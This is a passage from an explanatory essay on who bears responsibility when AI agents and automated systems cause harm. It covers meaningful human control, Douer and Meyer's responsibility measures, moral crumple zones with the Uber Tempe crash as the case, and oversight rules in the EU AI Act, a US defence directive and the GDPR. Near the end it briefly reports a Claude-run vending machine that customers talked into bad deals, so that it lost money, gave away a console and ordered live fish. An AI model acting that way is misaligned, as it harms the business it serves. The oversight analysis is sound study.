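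One view is that the doctor can't be responsible, because nobody is answerable for something she couldn't change. This view rests on the premise, stated in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018), that people can be responsible for a system only if they can control it and its consequences. If the programmers couldn't foresee the case, there may be a responsibility gap, a harm for which no particular person is properly responsible.

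The opposing view is that the doctor took on responsibility earlier, when she accepted the shift knowing that the agent would act on her answers. Similarly, a doctor who leaves standing orders is responsible for what the nurses do under them while she sleeps. If handing decisions to a machine ended this kind of responsibility, a hospital could avoid it by buying software.

The two sides disagree partly because "responsible" has several meanings. Douer and Meyer distinguish four. Role responsibility is a duty, such as the doctor's duty to watch the agent. Causal responsibility is how much she contributed to the outcome. Legal responsibility, or liability, is what the law can hold her accountable for, and moral responsibility is whether she deserves praise or blame. A person can have the duty to watch and almost no causal responsibility. The triage professionals were in roughly this position.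 The researchers had told them they were answerable for the agent, but they didn't feel responsible for its decisions.

Accepting a system also counts for less when someone had little choice. A senior doctor who recommended the agent has accepted it in a stronger sense than a nurse who can avoid supervising it only by refusing to work. Neither has accepted consequences they could not have been expected to foresee. So if earlier choices can make a person responsible, we need a test for which choices do.

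### Tracking and tracing

The best-known test comes from Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They set two conditions for meaningful human control:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
- **Tracing:** it is always possible to trace an outcome back to at least one person involved in designing or operating the system.

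Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, explain tracking with a thermometer. The mercury responds to temperature but not humidity, so it tracks only temperature. In this sense, the triage agent tracks the doctor's answers but not what a patient has said about ventilators.

They also say that the person to whom a decision is traced must have a proper moral and technical understanding of the system and its possible effects. Someone who supervises a self-driving car without knowing the traffic rules doesn't meet this requirement.

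Neither condition requires a person to decide individual cases, so a team whose supervisor has no override could meet both. But a decision may be traced to someone other than the supervisor. The decision about the teacher might be traced to a programmer who knew that the thresholds ignored free beds and understood what this could do to a patient. In that case the programmer is answerable rather than the doctor. If nobody understood this, the system fails the tracing condition, and a supervisor who also doesn't understand it can't fix that.

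### Four properties

The two conditions are hard to apply in engineering, so Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues derived four more concrete properties from them. The group, whose fields range from computer science to philosophy and design, developed these properties through discussion and did not test them in an experiment.

- People have defined the situations in which the system may operate, on moral as well as technical grounds, and the agent stays within them.
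- People and agents have compatible pictures of the task, of their surroundings and of what each of them can do.
- People have enough ability and authority to act on their responsibility.
- Clear links connect what the agent does with decisions by people who are aware of their moral responsibility. Anyone who makes such a decision knows at the time that she is responsible for it, and an investigator can later work back from an outcome to the decisions behind it.

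The table applies the conditions and properties to the two kinds of supervisor.

| Requirement | Supervisor with an override | Supervisor without an override |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | The team can respond to what she learns during the task | The team responds only to reasons that people gave it beforehand |
| Tracing | Can lead to her for decisions she reviewed and let stand | Can lead to her only through her instructions |
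| Moral limits | She can step in when a case falls outside them | The agent has to recognise them by itself |
| Compatible pictures | She has to know what the agent is doing now | She has to know what her answers will make it do |
| Ability and authority | Authority over every case, but ability only where she has time | Authority over her answers, none over the case |
| Links | Records show what she saw and what she let stand | Records show her answers and who wrote the rest of the rule |

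Ability and authority matter most to the dispute. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt a rule from earlier research on people and machines:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

Without an override, the doctor's authority ends when she hands in the questionnaire. She can be responsible for her answers, as far as she could understand their effects, but not for withholding a bed from the teacher.

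An override gives her authority over every case, but not necessarily the ability to use it. The supervisor of five agents in the earlier example could review at most 90 of their 300 decisions an hour. A hospital that held her responsible for all 300 would break the rule, even though she had the formal power to stop any of them. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues make a similar point about a manager who has the final say on hiring but merely signs off on an AI system's recommendations.

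They consider all four properties necessary but not sufficient for meaningful human control, and treat each as a matter of degree. They also admit that a system under meaningful human control can still do things society finds unacceptable, since the people in control may have bad aims.

### Blaming the nearest person

In practice, people may blame a supervisor for far more than this rule allows. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) called such a supervisor a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argued that when an automated system fails, the person nearest to it can take the blame despite having had little control over what happened, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

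A crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 fits part of this description. An Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

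The board found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures and poor oversight of the people in its test cars among the contributing factors. Prosecutors charged Vasquez but not the company. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

Vasquez bore some responsibility for the crash, because she had a brake pedal and was supposed to be watching the road. But Uber had given her a job in which people predictably stop paying attention, and she alone faced criminal charges. A triage supervisor with no override would be more clearly a scapegoat if the hospital blamed her, since she couldn't have saved the patient even with perfect attention.

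Blame can also fall on senior managers. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, give the example of the bank UBS, which lost more than $2 billion in 2011 through one trader's unauthorised deals. An inquiry found that the bank had failed to act on a warning from its own systems, and its chief executive and the co-heads of its equities team resigned. Douer and Meyer question whether people should always have to resign in such cases, because many warning systems raise so many false alarms that ignoring a warning can be reasonable.

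### Measuring a person's share

A 2018 measure by Douer and Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, quantifies how much a person contributes to what an automated system does. It covers only causal responsibility and uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a choice between two options, entropy runs from 0, when one option is certain, to 1, when both are equally likely.

Responsibility = H(outcome | automation) ÷ H(outcome)

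H(outcome) is the total uncertainty about the outcome. H(outcome | automation) is the uncertainty that remains once you know everything the automation sensed, concluded and chose. If the agent's choice determines the outcome, no uncertainty remains, so a supervisor who cannot override the agent scores 0.

Suppose instead that an agent sends half of all patients to intensive care and half to the ward, and that a nurse reverses 5% of its decisions at random. The total uncertainty is 1. Once you know the agent's choice, there is a 95% chance that it stands and a 5% chance that she reverses it. The remaining uncertainty is

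−0.95 × log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 × log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29

Her responsibility is therefore about 0.29, even though her reversals are unrelated to the patients. The next table extends the example by assuming that the agent is wrong 5% of the time, equally often in both directions, and that its own data does not reveal which decisions are wrong.

| What the nurse does | Responsibility | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
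| Has no override | 0 | 95% |
| Reviews every decision and agrees | 0 | 95% |
| Reverses 5% at random | 0.29 | 90.5% |
| Reverses exactly the agent's errors | 0.29 | 100% |
| Ignores the agent and tosses a coin | 1 | 50% |
| Reverses every decision | 0 | 5% |

The score measures how unpredictable a person makes the outcome, not how well she uses her power or how much blame she deserves. A nurse who corrects every error gets the same score as one who interferes at random, and deciding by coin toss gets the highest possible score. A nurse who reverses every one of the agent's decisions scores 0, because her decisions are perfectly predictable from the agent's.

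The formula also leaves out what the doctor did before the task. Her answers to the questionnaire are part of the agent's rule, so the formula counts their effect as the agent's. An older measure that Douer and Meyer discuss would instead give her a score of 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before her own action would make a difference. If she had answered "no priority" on profession, the teacher would have qualified for intensive care. No other change was needed, so the doctor's score is 1. The programmers who set the threshold would also score 1. The measure shows that both choices mattered but doesn't divide the blame. Douer and Meyer set it aside because it describes one known event, whereas a designer needs an average over many future ones.

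Their own measure is still useful for showing that authority doesn't guarantee influence. They applied it to an autonomous weapon whose operator could override every decision and always acted rationally. The operator's responsibility fell below 20% when the weapon was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, and was close to zero when the weapon was more than three times as good. These figures assume that the operator and the weapon's designers value the possible outcomes in the same way. If they disagree strongly, the operator has reason to rely less on the weapon, and the operator's responsibility rises.

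The score was the same whether the operator had to authorise each attack or could only abort it, because the model does not include time. In practice, the difference between the two could be very large if the operator freezes, since an attack that needs authorisation would not happen, while one that the operator can only abort would go ahead.

Douer and Meyer assume a rational operator, who would not reverse decisions at random, but real people can interfere too much. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019), students sorted items as intact or defective with help from a system. When the system was much better at this than they were, using its advice optimally would have given them a responsibility score of 12%. They scored 43% because they overestimated their own ability and relied on the system too little. Douer and Meyer call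 this higher-than-optimal responsibility. Comparing a person's score with the optimal score can therefore reveal harmful interference that the person's score alone can't.

They added a more direct check in 2023, when they adapted their approach to single events. Alongside a person's share in forming the information behind a decision, they now score how reasonable her action was:

Reasonability = e^(expected value of her action) ÷ e^(expected value of the best action)

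In their example, an alarm signals a problem. Based on the alarm alone, there is a 72% chance that the problem is real. Based only on what the operator has seen herself, the chance is 1%, and combining the two gives about 8%. The expected value is 7.6 for ignoring the alarm and −8.4 for acting on it. She ignores it, the problem turns out to be real, and the loss is 20. Her decision still scores 1, the highest possible value, because it was the best choice given what she knew.

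Under this check, a nurse who reverses a clearly correct decision for no reason would score close to zero. Of the measures Douer and Meyer offer, this second score comes closest to solving the problem of random reversals. But it depends on the units used for the values. An action that is worse than the best one by 1 unit scores 0.37, but if the units are a tenth as large, the gap becomes 10 and the same action scores about 0.00005. And when two patients with the same prospects need one bed, people disagree about the values themselves, so there is no agreed number to put into the formula.

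Douer and Meyer say their measures could help in legal disputes, where some courts divide damages according to how much each party contributed. The 2018 score would be a poor guide for this, and they say an average can't determine responsibility for a single past event. They also say they don't recommend any particular way of involving people. A hospital could raise its nurses' scores by giving them a worse agent.

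### What the rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, including those for emergency patient triage, so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output in a particular case, and stop it. Another article requires organisations that use such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

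The Act therefore requires that people be able to supervise and intervene, but generally not that a person make each decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd, where two people normally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

The supervision-only agent in the triage study would probably fail Article 14, because the professionals could not reverse its decisions or stop it. But Article 14 doesn't apply yet. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists, such as triage, and the later one is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. An agent that handles a manager's mail would probably not count as high-risk, so Article 14 would never apply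 to it.

The AI Act excludes military systems. In the United States, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, requires designers of autonomous weapons to ensure that the people in charge of the weapons can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A US government paper from 2018 called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can vary with the weapon and the situation. People can exercise this judgement by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without having to choose each target.

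The directive provides for weapons that select and attack targets without further human involvement once someone has activated them. Senior officials normally have to approve such a weapon before its formal development and again before its use, although the deputy secretary can waive this in cases of urgent military need. The department also commits to being able to disengage or deactivate AI systems that behave in unintended ways. The directive therefore requires human judgement and a way to shut a system down, but not a human decision about each attack. For an individual attack, control exercised beforehand can be enough under the directive, whereas Article 14 would usually require that someone be able to intervene.

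Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation comes closer to requiring a human decision. Douer and Meyer note that it gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. They expect organisations to comply by adding a person who mostly follows the system. Their most extreme example, taken from the debate over weapons, is an operator in an isolated room who presses a button to fire whenever a light comes on, and who is therefore in the loop but contributes nothing.

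### Oversight on paper

Adding a nominal supervisor can leave the people affected by a decision worse off. *Humanwashing*, the 2026 critique of the phrase "human in the loop", points out that some data-protection rights apply only to fully automated decisions. A company may therefore remove those rights by adding a person to the process, even if that person changes nothing. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, would have created a similar incentive to add a person, because it excluded systems in which a person played a role.

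*Humanwashing* also draws on the work of Ben Green, who studies government algorithms and argues that oversight policies let public agencies "shirk accountability for any harms that result". An agency can buy a flawed system, assign an employee to oversee it and blame her when something goes wrong. The employee serves as a moral crumple zone, and her role lets the agency show a regulator that it has human oversight.

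This danger is a reason to reject nominal oversight, but not to make people decide every case. An employee who signs every decision without time to read the files can be as nominal a supervisor as one who watches a screen. *Humanwashing* proposes studying how often people override AI systems, what they can see and whether their interventions have any effect. This would be informative, but a count of overrides would need the same caution as the 2018 responsibility score, because people can override often and still do it badly.

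AI agents also make it harder to say which organisation should answer for a decision. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how Anthropic's Claude ran a vending machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. One company may train the model behind such an agent, another may build it into a product, and a third may deploy it, while customers may talk the agent into bad deals. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act assumes clearer roles than this, and that its approach to oversight seems ill suited to systems meant to run largely without people. Their criticism shows that one company may lack the information it needs to oversee what another has built, not that nobody is responsible.

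Good records would help, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues say that an investigator should be able to trace an outcome back to the decisions behind it. In the teacher's case, the records would show who decided that the thresholds would not depend on the number of free beds, who at the hospital approved the agent, what tests they had seen, and what the doctor had learned about the effect of her answers. If nobody had told her that her three preferences together could keep a severely ill patient out of intensive care, most of the responsibility would lie with the people who built and approved the agent. If she had seen a simulation of this exact case and kept her answers, she would share the responsibility, even though she could do nothing once the teacher arrived.
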